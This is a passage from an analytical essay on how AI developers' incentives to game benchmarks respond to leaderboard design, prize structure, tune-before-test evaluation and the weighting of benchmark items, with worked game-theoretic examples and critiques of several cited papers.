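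In their game, Chen and colleagues add the developer's training to the evaluator's as if the two were interchangeable. But if a developer has much better data than the evaluator, the training that the evaluator gives every model won't capture all the gains from that data, and private preparation can still be worthwhile.

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs almost no training data. The evaluator first trains the model by reinforcement learning on a single example with a known answer, to teach it the format. The evaluator then trains the model on the test questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the initial example moved the MATH500 score by less than one point. Scores were also nearly the same on questions held out of training, so the models hadn't just adapted to particular questions.

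They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter maths model and several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same training, that lead almost disappeared. Much of the published improvement therefore looks like familiarity with the task, which an evaluator can supply with a little training. The exception was a model trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it kept a consistent lead. That lead may well be real ability, though it could also come from preparation that a short course of training doesn't reproduce.

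### What the game leaves out

Noise in test scores makes a pure equilibrium with some benchmark-targeted effort possible, as in the contest with private skills. It also limits how much tuning is useful. Chen and colleagues state that more capable models have higher score ceilings, but their assumptions guarantee only that the ceilings are no lower, so heavy tuning could leave two models in the right order with scores too close for a noisy test to tell apart.

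Another obstacle is the expense to the evaluator, who has to fine-tune every model for every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues argue that a leaderboard could offset this by using fewer benchmarks, since the rankings agree more. That seems reasonable for models of the size they tested, but much less so for the largest ones.

Evaluators also need permission to fine-tune a developer's model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers don't easily allow outsiders to do this, and they blame the providers. A leaderboard that requires fine-tuning may therefore have to leave out some of the models that people most want to compare. A developer whose rank depends heavily on private preparation would have a particular reason to refuse, but developers in the game can't opt out.

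A tune-before-test ranking measures how good models become after training on a task. That suits a company that plans to fine-tune a model itself, but even a perfect ranking of this kind might not be what a company needs if it will use the model without that training. Chen and colleagues accept that their method may blur the difference between a model's general ability and its capacity to adapt.

The game's largest omission is effort to improve real capability. In the game, a developer that stops training for the benchmark saves the money. Whether a real lab would put the freed effort into improving real capability depends, as in the one-developer model, on whether its total effort can expand.

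Competition for rank could itself push developers to improve real capability. Once tuning had made benchmark-specific training useless, first place would still be worth 10 to Birch, but Birch could win it only by building a better model. If that cost less than 10, the idle equilibrium would disappear again, and Ash and Birch would return to a race with no pure equilibrium. This time, though, their spending would improve the models, and the top-ranked model would be the more capable one.

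## What larger prizes and cheaper benchmark-specific work do to the split

In the last two sections, developers responded to fixed prizes and fixed returns to each kind of work. Both can change, for example if investors start to focus more on first place or AI tools speed up routine benchmark preparation.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that a more skewed prize scheme raises every contestant's expected score and shrinks the group that manipulates. They therefore advise organisers to make prizes more skewed as AI improves. Both the conclusion and the advice depend on what "more skewed" means and on how rivals react.

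### What counts as a more skewed prize

Qiu and colleagues call one prize scheme more skewed than another if every gap between consecutive prizes is at least as large. For four contestants, prizes of (6, 4, 3, 0) are more skewed than (6, 5, 4, 3), because the gaps are 2, 1 and 3 instead of 1, 1 and 1. In this example, the more skewed scheme also costs less, 13 instead of 18, and pays nothing for last place. A prize for last place gives nobody a reason to improve, so they conclude that an organiser should never offer one.

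If last place earns nothing in either scheme, each prize is the sum of the gaps below it. The more skewed scheme therefore pays at least as much at every rank, and costs more in total unless the two are identical. Prizes of (12, 6, 0) count as more skewed than (6, 3, 0), although first place gets two-thirds of the money in both. The definition can't rank (6, 3, 0) against (5, 4, 0), which both cost 9, because the first scheme has the larger gap at the top and the second has the larger gap below it. The same is true of any two different ways of dividing the same budget when last place gets nothing. The claim is therefore about larger prizes, and can't help an organiser with a fixed budget decide how to divide it.

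Inflation can also rise while the group of manipulators shrinks. In the last contest example with private skills, a prize of 200 made manipulators of contestants with a skill below a third, meaning they did only benchmark-targeted work. A prize of 800 lowers that threshold to 0.21. A contestant with a skill of 0.25 then no longer counts as a manipulator, but only because it now also does 0.17 units of genuine work, which add 0.04 to its ability. Its benchmark-targeted effort rises from 2 to 3.68, and its score overstates its ability by 1.54 points instead of 1.10.

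### Whether everyone aims higher

A contestant's expected prize is the prize for last place plus, for each gap between consecutive prizes, the size of the gap times the chance of finishing above it. Aiming higher raises all of those chances, and wider gaps make each increase worth more. So if the gaps widen and its rivals don't react, a contestant will aim at least as high as before.

But the rivals face the same larger prizes. If they aim higher too, an extra point may become worth less to this contestant. Qiu and colleagues get from the individual response to the equilibrium by citing Reny's theorem for symmetric games, but that theorem proves only that a monotone equilibrium exists. It doesn't compare the equilibria of games with different prizes.

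The missing step would be easier if contestants always responded to tougher rivals by aiming higher, which economists call strategic complementarity. Vives and Van Zandt, in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, prove that games with this property have a greatest and a least equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and a change that encourages every player to aim higher normally raises both. Contests need not have strategic complementarity, because a contestant that is already far behind may give up when the leader pulls further ahead.

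Roy and Sabarwal (2010), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*, study games in which each player does less when the others do more. A change that encourages everyone has a direct effect on each player and an opposing effect through its rivals. They prove that a higher equilibrium exists if the opposing effect never outweighs the direct one. In one of their examples, two firms share a subsidy on output, and a firm that gets less than a third of it produces less because its rival expands. In another, three players compete for a shared reward, and raising the reward makes all of them try harder as long as none is certain to succeed.

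Roy and Sabarwal also note that a symmetric equilibrium cannot fall when each player's strategies can be ranked on a single scale from low to high. This would rule out a fall if all contestants had the same known skill. But when skill is private, a strategy sets a score for every level of skill, and some of those scores can fall while the rest rise.

This happens in an example that satisfies Qiu and colleagues' assumptions. Two contestants compete for one prize. Each has an expected score of θ√*a* + √*b*, where θ is skill, *a* is genuine effort and *b* is benchmark-targeted effort. A unit of either kind of effort costs 1. Almost all contestants have a skill of 3, but a few have a skill of 2. A contestant with expected score *x* beats a rival with expected score *y* with probability *x*³/(*x*³ + *y*³), as happens when scores independently follow Weibull distributions with shape parameter 3.

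| Prize | Expected score with a skill of 3 | Expected score with a skill of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| **20** | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| **100** | 22.0 | 3.2 |
| **400** | 41.3 | 2.8 |

As the prize grows from 20 to 100, the less skilled contestant aims for a lower score. Its rival is almost certainly strong and now aims for 22, so the less skilled contestant's chance of winning drops from about 4% to 0.3%. An extra point adds only 0.29 to its expected prize money, down from 0.55, even though the prize is five times as large. With square-root returns, it always does four units of genuine work for each unit of benchmark-targeted work, so its ability falls from 3.1 to 2.6 as its score falls.

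The claim that every type aims higher is therefore false in general, and the claim about manipulators depends on it. If a larger prize makes weak contestants aim lower, some who took up genuine work because of the contest may drop it and return to manipulation. The comparison between a contest and no contest still holds.

However, discouragement should not be treated as the normal case. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the popular idea that unequal skill reduces effort has no robust theoretical foundation, at least in single-round contests. Larger gaps between prizes also raise everyone's effort in one well-studied kind of contest, where contestants know only their own skill, effort determines rank exactly, and costs are proportional to effort. Goel (2022) analyses this kind of contest in *Optimal grading contests*. Each contestant's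 equilibrium effort is the sum of the prize gaps, each multiplied by a positive number that depends on the contestant's own skill.

The difference comes from luck. When effort determines rank exactly, more skilled rivals finish ahead of a weak contestant whether or not they work harder, so their extra effort doesn't leave the weak contestant worse off. When luck also affects rank, the weak contestant has a chance of winning, and stronger rivals reduce that chance by working harder.

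### Dividing a fixed budget

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explained why gaps matter more than the level of prizes. Two identical workers compete for a high wage *W*₁ and a low wage *W*₂, and the output of each is effort plus luck. In a pure equilibrium, each works until

marginal cost of effort = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) · *g*(0),

where *g*(0) is the probability density of a tie in luck. Raising both wages by the same amount changes nothing, because the workers compete only for the difference.

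Less noise has the same effect as a larger gap. If each developer's score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five points, *g*(0) is about 0.056, so with a prize gap of 10 an extra point is worth 0.56. Halving the error doubles that to 1.13, just as doubling the gap would. A more precise leaderboard therefore gives evenly matched developers a stronger incentive for whatever raises the score, including benchmark-targeted work. (If the noise becomes too small, the pure equilibrium disappears.)

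With only two workers and a single gap, there is no question of how to divide prizes among ranks. Goel's formula shows what happens with three contestants. Suppose that a unit of effort costs a contestant *c*, which is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the gap between first and second place is *G*₁ and the gap between second and third is *G*₂, the contestant's effort is

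2*G*₁(−ln *c* − 1 + *c*) + 2*G*₂(1 − *c*).

The schemes below all cost 9.

| Prizes | Effort at *c* = 0.1 | Effort at *c* = 0.5 | Effort at *c* = 0.8 | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(5, 4, 0)** | 10.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 5 |
| **(6, 3, 0)** | 13.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 6 |
| **(9, 0, 0)** | 25.2 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 9 |

Shifting prize money to the top ranks makes the most able contestants work harder and the others work less. Average effort rises because the most able respond so strongly.

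Moldovanu and Sela (2001) proved a general version of this result. When skill is private and costs are linear or concave, putting the whole budget into first prize produces the most total effort. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, find that when contests compete for entrants, an organiser who wants effort should still give everything to the winner, whatever the other organisers do. An organiser who mainly wants many entrants above a certain level of skill should instead give equal prizes to the top few.

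Convex costs can reverse the advice. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021) note in *From Monopoly to Competition* that Moldovanu and Sela's results vary when costs are convex. In the three-person example, if the cost is *c* times the square of effort, winner-takes-all still does better than (6, 3, 0), with an average effort of 2.33 against 2.17. If the cost is *c* times the fourth power of effort, (6, 3, 0) does slightly better, with 1.42 against 1.39. Additional effort is then so costly for the most able contestants that it makes sense to encourage the others.

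In contrast to the winner-takes-all conclusion, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) prove in *Turning Up the Heat* that more unequal prizes always discourage effort when contestants are identical and have convex costs. Making the whole competition bigger or adding contestants also discourages effort. They argue that softer grading curves and less aggressive promotion systems can therefore increase output as well as equality.

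Their contestants are equally matched and know each other's costs, so competition uses up the entire value of the prizes. With three contestants and a budget of 9, each spends 3 on average however the organiser divides the money. A single big prize makes them randomise between very low and very high effort, and when costs are convex, uneven effort gives less output for the same cost. If cost is the square of effort, average effort is 1.66 with prizes of (5, 4, 0), 1.63 with (6, 3, 0) and 1.50 with (9, 0, 0).

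So with the same budget and quadratic costs, winner-takes-all is the best of these schemes when skill is private and the worst when contestants are identical. *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) connects the two cases by allowing any finite number of private skill levels. It shows that under linear or concave costs, winner-takes-all is the unique best scheme whenever contestants are at all uncertain about their rivals' skill. Moving money between lower prizes, such as from third to second place, can raise or lower effort. With two skill levels and linear costs, it raises effort when skilled contestants are common enough and lowers it when they are rare.

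The leading language-model developers probably fall somewhere between the two cases, since they know a good deal about each other's abilities but not everything.

#### From total effort to the split

None of these results about budgets distinguishes genuine effort from benchmark-targeted effort, but they are still relevant to the split because contestants of different skill divide their added effort differently when they aim for a higher score. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, the contest led the contestant with a skill of 3 to add 1.5 units of genuine work and 0.5 units of benchmark-targeted work. The contestant with a skill of 0.2 added one unit, all of it benchmark-targeted.

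A top-heavy scheme shifts incentive from contestants like the second to those like the first. This is a better argument for steep prizes than the one Qiu and colleagues give, because it doesn't require a larger budget. But it assumes that skill helps only with genuine work, and in the version of the model where genuine work has a ceiling, even very able contestants eventually turn to benchmark-targeted work to gain more points.

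Leaderboard operators mostly don't pay the prizes, but they control what they publish. In Goel's application to grades, a grade is valuable because of what it reveals about a person's ability, so finer grades produce more unequal rewards. The grading scheme that maximises effort always identifies the single best performer. Depending on how ability is distributed, it may then rank everyone else, rank only those near the top, or sort the rest into at most two broad grades. An operator could imitate the last option by naming a winner and putting the other models into tiers. A developer in the middle of a tier would then gain little from overtaking its neighbour, but one just below a tier boundary would gain more than before.

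### Steep prizes and the race to overtake

Qiu and colleagues' advice seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' leaderboard game, in which large prize gaps make overtaking worthwhile. If overtaking costs Birch 4 and the gap between first and second prize doubles from 10 to 20, Ash and Birch's combined spending rises from 6 to 16 on average, with all of the increase going to benchmark-specific training. The weaker model then comes first 48% of the time instead of 42%.

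The disagreement is about how developers can respond to a larger prize. Ability is fixed in Chen and colleagues' game, so a larger prize can only increase benchmark-targeted effort. In Qiu and colleagues' contest, developers can also increase genuine effort. The first assumption suits short periods and the second suits longer ones. A month before a release, a developer can still fine-tune its model on benchmark-like tasks but has little time to find a better architecture. Over two years, it can do both. A sudden prize, such as a funding round that depends on next month's ranking, is therefore likely to produce mostly benchmark-targeted work, while a prize that developers can see coming gives them a reason to build better models.

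Even then, a larger prize can also increase benchmark-targeted work. An evaluator can limit this by making such work less useful, as tune-before-test does, but larger prizes require more common training. In the earlier example, which uses the learning curve that Chen and colleagues fitted, a model needs 10(1 + *t*) units of training to overtake its neighbour after *t* units of common training. To deter overtaking, the evaluator needs 99 units of common training if the prize gap is worth 1,000 units, and 199 if it is worth 2,000. If the prize gap doubles and the evaluator's budget doesn't, common training may no longer deter overtaking.

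### When AI speeds up benchmark-targeted work

Making benchmark-targeted work easier can change the split even if prizes stay the same. Qiu and colleagues assume that more capable AI tools (a higher γ) raise the return on mechanistic work but not on creative work.

When benchmark-targeted work returns more, both of the skill thresholds that apply without prizes provably rise, so more contestants do only benchmark-targeted work and fewer do only genuine work. In the earlier logarithmic example, benchmark-targeted work returned log(1 + *b*) and the thresholds were 0.5 and 3. If better tools triple that return, so that γ goes from 1 to 3, the thresholds rise to 1 and 21.

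Before the tools improved, a contestant with a skill of 3 did 2 units of genuine work and no benchmark-targeted work. With the better tools, it does 1.30 units of each. Its score rises from 3.30 to 5.00, but its ability falls from 3.30 to 2.50. Its model gets worse because the contestant takes up benchmark-targeted work, and with convex costs, the increase in total effort raises the cost of each unit of genuine work. If each unit of effort had a constant cost, the contestant would add benchmark-targeted work without cutting genuine work, and its ability would stay the same.

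In a contest, better tools for benchmark-targeted work could raise or lower the threshold below which contestants do only that work. They make the work more attractive, but they also lead contestants to aim higher and do more of it, which lowers the return on doing still more. In the example, if an extra point brings 2 in expected prize money, the first effect is stronger, and doubling γ from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from a third to a half.

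Qiu and colleagues also claim that better tools never lower any contestant's equilibrium score. Their proof copies the one for larger prizes and has the same gap, since it also holds rivals' targets fixed.

#### When scores stop revealing skill

If γ is low enough, every contestant does some genuine work, so a more skilled contestant always has a higher expected score. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

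As γ rises, the weakest contestants stop doing genuine work first. At first, they all have the same expected score, while stronger contestants still have higher ones. Eventually the return to benchmark-targeted work becomes so high that even the most skilled contestant would do worse by moving a single unit of effort to genuine work. Everyone then chooses the same mix and the same target, a pooling equilibrium in which luck alone determines the ranking.

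If the highest skill in the logarithmic example is 3, all contestants pool without prizes once γ reaches 21. Each then does 6 units of benchmark-targeted work, and another unit of either kind of work would add 3 points. If each extra point also brings 2 in prize money, contestants do more benchmark-targeted work and its returns diminish further, so they don't all pool until γ reaches 57. Competition for prizes therefore raises the γ at which scores become uninformative, but it also increases score inflation at lower values of γ.

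The threshold also depends on how skilled the best contestants are. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI may help people learn, which would raise the threshold, or may lead them to rely on it instead of learning, which would lower it. They describe the long run as a race between the tools' capability and their users' skill.

But pooling occurs only if the first unit of genuine work has a limited return even for the most skilled contestant. With square-root returns, the first small amount of any work is extremely productive, so everyone does some genuine work however good the tools are. If each unit of effort costs 1 and there are no prizes, a contestant with skill θ and tools of quality γ scores (θ² + γ²)/2. Contestants with skills of 3 and 2 score 5 and 2.5 when γ is 1, and 54.5 and 52 when γ is 10. The better tools add the same amount to both scores, so the gap stays at 2.5 points and is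 just as informative if the noise hasn't changed.

The pooling result also fits a job applicant's take-home test better than a benchmark for AI models. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a contestant who makes no effort has an expected score of zero, regardless of skill. A language model, however, can score above zero on its existing ability, without any benchmark-specific work. If all developers added the same ten points through such work, every score would be inflated, but the more capable model would still rank first.

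### When AI helps with genuine work too

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that AI might improve people's skills, but they assume that it doesn't directly make creative work more productive. They support this assumption mainly with studies from 2023. One found large speed gains from GitHub Copilot on well-specified coding tasks. Another found that GPT-4 still needed people to design systems and break problems down. A third found that AI improved management consultants' performance on some tasks but worsened it on tasks that required combining many kinds of context.

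The tools in these studies are now several generations old. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading AI developers and producing new mathematical ideas as well as routine code. GPT-4's need for human direction is therefore weak evidence about how a developer would use AI today.

The definition of mechanistic work is also a problem. Qiu and colleagues draw the boundary between routine and non-routine work around what AI can currently do, and they say it moves as technology advances. If everything AI can do counts as mechanistic, then AI helps only with mechanistic work by definition. But mechanistic work will then come to include discovering better training methods, which raises a model's ability. The assumption that AI helps only with *b* holds in the sense that matters to users only if the work AI speeds up leaves ability unchanged.

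Suppose instead that AI multiplies the return on genuine work by λ and the return on benchmark-targeted work by κ. In the square-root example, the score becomes λθ√*a* + κγ√*b*, and the best ratio of the two efforts is

*a*/*b* = (λθ)²/(κγ)².

If AI helps genuine and benchmark-targeted work equally, λ and κ cancel and the ratio of genuine to benchmark-targeted effort stays at θ²/γ². With θ = 2 and γ = 1, a developer puts 80% of its effort into genuine work, with or without AI's help. If AI doubles only the return on benchmark-targeted work, the genuine share falls to 50%. If it doubles only the return on genuine work, the share rises to 94%.

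If AI doubles both returns and effort has a constant price, the ratio stays the same, but the developer does four times as much of each kind of work. Its gain in ability quadruples, and so does the number of points by which its score overstates that ability. For a developer that earns money only from its score, an equal improvement in both returns has the same effect on effort as a higher reward per point. In the logarithmic example, tripling both returns moves the thresholds from 0.5 to 1/3 and from 3 to 7, just as the prize of 200 did.

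Developers also differ in the tools they have. Qiu and colleagues use a single γ for everyone, which is reasonable if all contestants subscribe to the same coding assistant. But a leading developer can use its own strongest model, perhaps before anyone else has access to it. The developer of the best model may therefore also be the best at benchmark-targeted work. Its scores would still stand out when AI does all the work, so pooling would be less likely, but part of its lead would come from inflation.

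#### Whether better tools call for steeper rewards

Qiu and colleagues argue that organisers must offer larger and steeper prizes as AI improves, to keep genuine work worthwhile. Their theorem compares larger and smaller prizes at a given level of AI capability, so it doesn't show that prizes must grow as AI improves. They also leave the trade-off between the prize budget and the gains in performance to future work.

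The one-developer example suggests that the advice can be wrong. There, the best reward per point of score was *p* = 2 for someone who valued ability at 5 per unit and counted the cost of all effort. If AI multiplies the two returns by λ and κ, the best reward becomes

*p* = 4λ²/(λ² + κ²).

When AI doubles only the return on benchmark-targeted work, the best reward falls from 2 to 0.8. Keeping the reward at 2 would give a surplus of 2.5, less than the 4.5 from offering no reward for score, because the developer would spend so much effort inflating its score. The best reward rises to 3.2 when AI doubles only the return on genuine work, and stays at 2 when AI doubles both returns.

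## Choosing and weighting benchmark items when developers respond

The reward *p* in the last example applied to the whole score. A benchmark designer can be more selective by weighting items differently, though most designers take a plain average. Haupt and colleagues ask what the weights should be if a lab will train for whatever raises its score.

### The lab's response and the best weights

A lab can do several kinds of training, such as pretraining on raw text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning. Let the vector *x* list how much it does of each. The item scores are

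*y* = *Ax* + ε,

where each entry of the matrix *A* is the number of points that one unit of an activity adds to an item, and ε is random error. The matrix Σ describes the errors, with each item's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between items elsewhere. The designer publishes *v*ᵀ*y*, which is the sum of the item scores after multiplying each by its weight in *v*.

Training costs ½*x*ᵀ*Cx*, where the matrix *C* sets how fast the marginal cost of each activity rises. The lab also dislikes risk, to a degree *r*, so it maximises

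*v*ᵀ*Ax* − ½*x*ᵀ*Cx* − ½*r* *v*ᵀΣ*v*.

One more unit of each activity earns *A*ᵀ*v* and costs *Cx*. Setting these equal gives the lab's response, *x* = *C*⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*. The risk term doesn't contain *x*, so noise has no effect on the lab's training once the weights are fixed.

With this response, the expected item scores are *Mv*, where *M* = *AC*⁻¹*A*ᵀ. Haupt and colleagues call *M* the items' improvability. Its entry for items *j* and *k* is the number of points item *j* gains when the designer adds one unit of weight to item *k*, so it is large when the same training helps both items.

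Now let *w* list how much society values a point on each item. The designer wants the value of the scores minus the lab's training costs and its burden of risk:

*w*ᵀ*Mv* − ½*v*ᵀ*Mv* − ½*r* *v*ᵀΣ*v*.

A little more weight adds *Mw* in value, *Mv* in training costs and *r*Σ*v* in risk. The best weights balance them, so (*M* + *r*Σ)*v* = *Mw*, or

*v*\* = (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*Mw*.

For a single item with an improvability of 4 and a risk-times-noise term *r*Σ of 1, the best weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 times *w*. If the noise variance quadruples, the best weight falls to half of *w*. If there is no noise, or the lab doesn't mind it, the best weight is *w*, however easy or hard the item is to improve. Improvability matters in this formula only because it determines how much progress the lab makes for the risk it bears.

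In the matrix version, the best weights can favor an item that society does not value. Suppose that one training activity raises two items equally, so every entry of *M* is 1. Society values the first item at 1 and the second at 0, but the first is noisier, with diagonal entries of 4 and 1 in *r*Σ. The best weights are then 0.11 for the first item and 0.44 for the second. The designer only needs the lab to do the training, and weighting the second item rewards that training with less risk. This works because the lab has no other way to raise the second item.

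Haupt and colleagues also drop the assumption that every unit of training adds the same number of points. The formula then has the weights *v* on both sides, since improvability depends on how much training the weights have already induced. If a single item's score after *x* units of training is log(1 + *x*), a unit of training costs 1 and *r*Σ is 1, then an item worth 6 should get a weight of 2, and an item worth 12 a weight of only 3. In more complicated cases, several sets of weights can satisfy the equation, and the designer has to compare them directly.

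### Two labs competing for a prize

Rescaling the weights changes nothing on a real leaderboard, so Haupt and colleagues add a version of their game with two identical labs that are not averse to risk. The lab with the higher score gets a larger prize. Users adopt only the winner's model, so half of the labs' combined effort is duplication.

The best weights have almost the same form as before, but a new number, which depends on the prize gap and can be negative, replaces *r*. Haupt and colleagues correctly note that competition preserves the rule's algebraic form, but a change in the number's sign reverses the practical advice about noisy items.

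Suppose two items are equally valuable and equally improvable (*w* and the diagonal of *M* are all 1, and no activity helps both), and their errors are independent with variances 1 and 4. The noisy item should get half the weight of the precise one when the prize gap is about 1.7, equal weight when it is about 4, and one and a half times the weight when it is 6.2. A large prize makes the labs train more than the results are worth, and a noisier score reduces their training just as a smaller prize would. A designer who doesn't control the prize can therefore weaken the incentive by making the score noisier, although few users would want a deliberately noisy leaderboard.

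### What the audit measured

Haupt and colleagues audited the multiple-choice questions in OLMES, a standard benchmark collection that includes MMLU and HellaSwag, to see how real items differ. They estimated improvability from EvoLM, a family of research models with 4 billion parameters. Starting from one version, they compared models that differed only in the amount of pretraining (three models), supervised fine-tuning (nine) or reinforcement learning (nine). For each item, they fitted a straight line through the models' probabilities of answering correctly, then used estimated prices to convert the slope into dollars.

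| Cheapest way to improve an item | Share of items | Median cost | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 50.3% | $8,500 | $0.0002 per example |
| **Reinforcement learning** | 35.4% | $104,000 | $0.0005 per prompt |
| **Pretraining** | 14.3% | $250,000 | $0.08 per million tokens |

The group medians seem to be the cost of raising the probability of a correct answer by a full 100 percentage points. Haupt and colleagues elsewhere give $4,200 as the median cost of a 10% improvement across the whole collection. An overall median can't be lower than the lowest group median, so the two sets of figures must use different units. If the group medians are for 100 points, a gain of ten points would cost about $850, $10,400 and $25,000 in the three groups.

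The price of fine-tuning also looks too low. Haupt and colleagues assume that an example has 50 tokens of question and 200 of answer, and that a large model generates it at $2.40 per million tokens. That comes to $0.0006, but their calculation also multiplies the question part by 0.75 and the answer part by 0.25. Correcting this would triple the cost of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would probably still be by far the cheapest method for many items, but reinforcement learning would become cheaper for some.

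Estimates for individual items are much less certain than the group medians. One HellaSwag item, about dogs performing tricks, ranks 1,489th in ease of improvement, but the 95% confidence interval for its rank runs from 194th to 13,373rd.

Haupt and colleagues estimated noise from another model family, PolyPythias, by measuring how much an item's result varied across eight training runs that differed only in their random starting point. After they adjusted for difficulty, HellaSwag had about three times as much unexplained noise as MMLU. HellaSwag's wrong answers were designed to fool weak models, so a small change in a model may flip its choice. But these models have only 410 million parameters. The leading models are far larger and probably answer most HellaSwag items correctly every time.

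It is also unclear how much noise in individual items matters. If errors are independent, they mostly cancel in an average over thousands of items. A lab should worry more about errors that many items share, such as those from an unlucky training run, but the audit estimates each item's variance separately.

To measure social value, Haupt and colleagues used a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate their tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. The researchers used a language model to match each benchmark item to the work activities it resembled. Every maths item scored worse than some general-knowledge item on both automation and human involvement. This measure reflects workers' preferences for their own jobs, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out consumers, scientists and safety. A designer who cared about research would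 presumably value maths more highly.

They do not combine the three measures into a set of weights, but they conclude that plain averages steer labs towards items that fine-tuning can improve, and that weights chosen with incentives in mind would reduce this distortion. Their formula implies that such weights would instead steer labs further towards those items. Suppose that two items are equally valuable and equally noisy (*r*Σ = 1), with improvabilities of 4 and 1 and no shared training. With equal weights of 1, the lab raises them by 4 points and 1 point. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.5, giving gains of 3.2 and 0.5, so the more improvable item gets an even larger share of the progress. This is efficient in the model because a point on either item is worth the same and the more improvable item takes less effort to raise.

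### Adding work that raises only the score

The more serious problem is that the vector *w* assigns value to item scores themselves, so a point counts equally whether the lab earned it by making its AI system more capable or by training on the answers. The game-theoretic model doesn't include any effort that is pure gaming, so a benchmark designer who used the formula would treat an easily gamed item as a highly improvable one and give it extra weight.

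The audit may contain an example of this. EvoLM's fine-tuning data consists of maths problems, yet fine-tuning was the most efficient way to improve scores on the HellaSwag item about dogs and an MMLU item on theories of public relations. Maths problems can hardly teach a model about either subject. They may have improved its general reasoning, or they may only have accustomed it to answering questions.

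In the simplest model that separates real capability from benchmark scores, a lab chooses how much genuine effort, *x*₁, and benchmark-targeted effort, *x*₂, to put into a single item. The score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, society values only *x*₁, and the cost is ½(*x*₁² + *x*₂²). If the item has weight *v*, the lab sets both *x*₁ and *x*₂ to *v*. Society then gets a value of *v* at a cost of *v*², so the surplus, *v* − *v*², is largest when *v* is ½.

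Haupt and colleagues' formula would give a weight of 1 because it counts both activities as valuable. At that weight, the lab produces one unit of ability at a total cost of 1, so the surplus is zero. Halving the weight raises the surplus to ¼.

The correction is easy to write in matrix form. Replace society's values for item scores with a vector *u* of its values for the activities themselves, and the best weights become

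*v*\* = (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*AC*⁻¹*u*.

The two formulas agree when each activity's value to society comes entirely from the points it adds. They diverge as gaming gets easier. Suppose each unit of benchmark-targeted effort adds γ points instead of one, and *r*Σ is 1.

| Points per unit of benchmark-targeted effort (γ) | Improvability | Weight if every point has value | Weight if only ability has value |
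|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **1** | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| **2** | 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

So a designer needs to know why an item is easy to improve. Estimating *u* would require checking whether the training that raises an item's score also helps on new tasks that measure the same ability, which is much harder than measuring how fast the score rises.

### Alignment matters more than correlation

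Economists analyzed this problem long before anyone applied it to benchmarks. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that if a worker's pay depends on something other than the employer's objective, the incentives will generally be imperfect even when the worker doesn't mind risk. In 2002, Baker treated distortion and risk as separate defects of a performance measure.

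Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents a simple version of the theory and mentions the toy case as an example. Let *f* list the value of each activity and *g* list its effect on the measure. With the same quadratic costs and no aversion to risk, the best bonus rate is

*f*·*g* / *g*·*g* = (|*f*|/|*g*|) cos θ,

where |*f*| and |*g*| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ, in this formula only, is the angle between them. In the toy case, *f* is (1, 0) and *g* is (1, 1). The angle is 45 degrees and the best rate is ½.

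The ratio of lengths only corrects for units. If a benchmark reports scores out of 1,000 instead of 100, each point should count for a tenth as much. The angle determines how much surplus the measure can produce. Even with the best weight, the surplus is cos²θ times what it would be if the designer could reward ability directly, so half of it is lost at 45 degrees.

Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up the common confusion of judging a measure by how closely it tracks the goal instead of by which actions it encourages. A company's earnings and its share price may move together because both follow the business cycle, but a manager paid on earnings still has a reason to neglect the long term.

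The same caution applies to the usual way of validating benchmarks, checking that they correlate with other measures of ability. If developers have never aimed at a new benchmark, larger models will tend to do better on it and on nearly everything else, so the correlation will be high. But it can't show what will happen once developers start training for the benchmark.

A designer can improve the angle by combining benchmarks that reward the same ability but have different shortcuts. Suppose the toy case has two such benchmarks. A unit of genuine effort adds a point to both, but each has its own kind of benchmark-targeted work. With equal weights, each shortcut affects only half of the total, and the largest possible surplus rises from ¼ to ⅓. With *n* benchmarks it is *n*/(2(*n* + 1)), which approaches the ideal of ½. Each added benchmark gives a developer something else to target, but it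 also reduces the reward for targeting any one of them.

### When can weights eliminate gaming?

In the toy case, the lab always does some benchmark-targeted work. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) identifies conditions under which an evaluator can eliminate it.

In this model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only certain features, such as a test score and a homework score. Each activity contributes to one or more features at a constant rate, and a feature rises with the total of these contributions, usually with diminishing returns. The evaluator combines the features into a final score, and the person allocates effort to maximise that score.

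In their main example, a student can study, which raises both scores, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 units to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Studying raises either score more slowly, but replacing an hour of it without lowering either score takes ⅔ of an hour of cheating and ⅔ of an hour of copying, or 1⅓ hours in total. A teacher who balances the two grades can therefore make studying the best use of all the student's time.

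In general, too, an evaluator can induce a given mix of activities unless the person could replace some of that effort with a smaller amount of other effort without lowering any feature. If such a replacement exists, no rule that rewards higher feature values can work, because the person would make the switch and spend the saved effort on raising the score further. Otherwise, a suitable set of weights will induce the mix.

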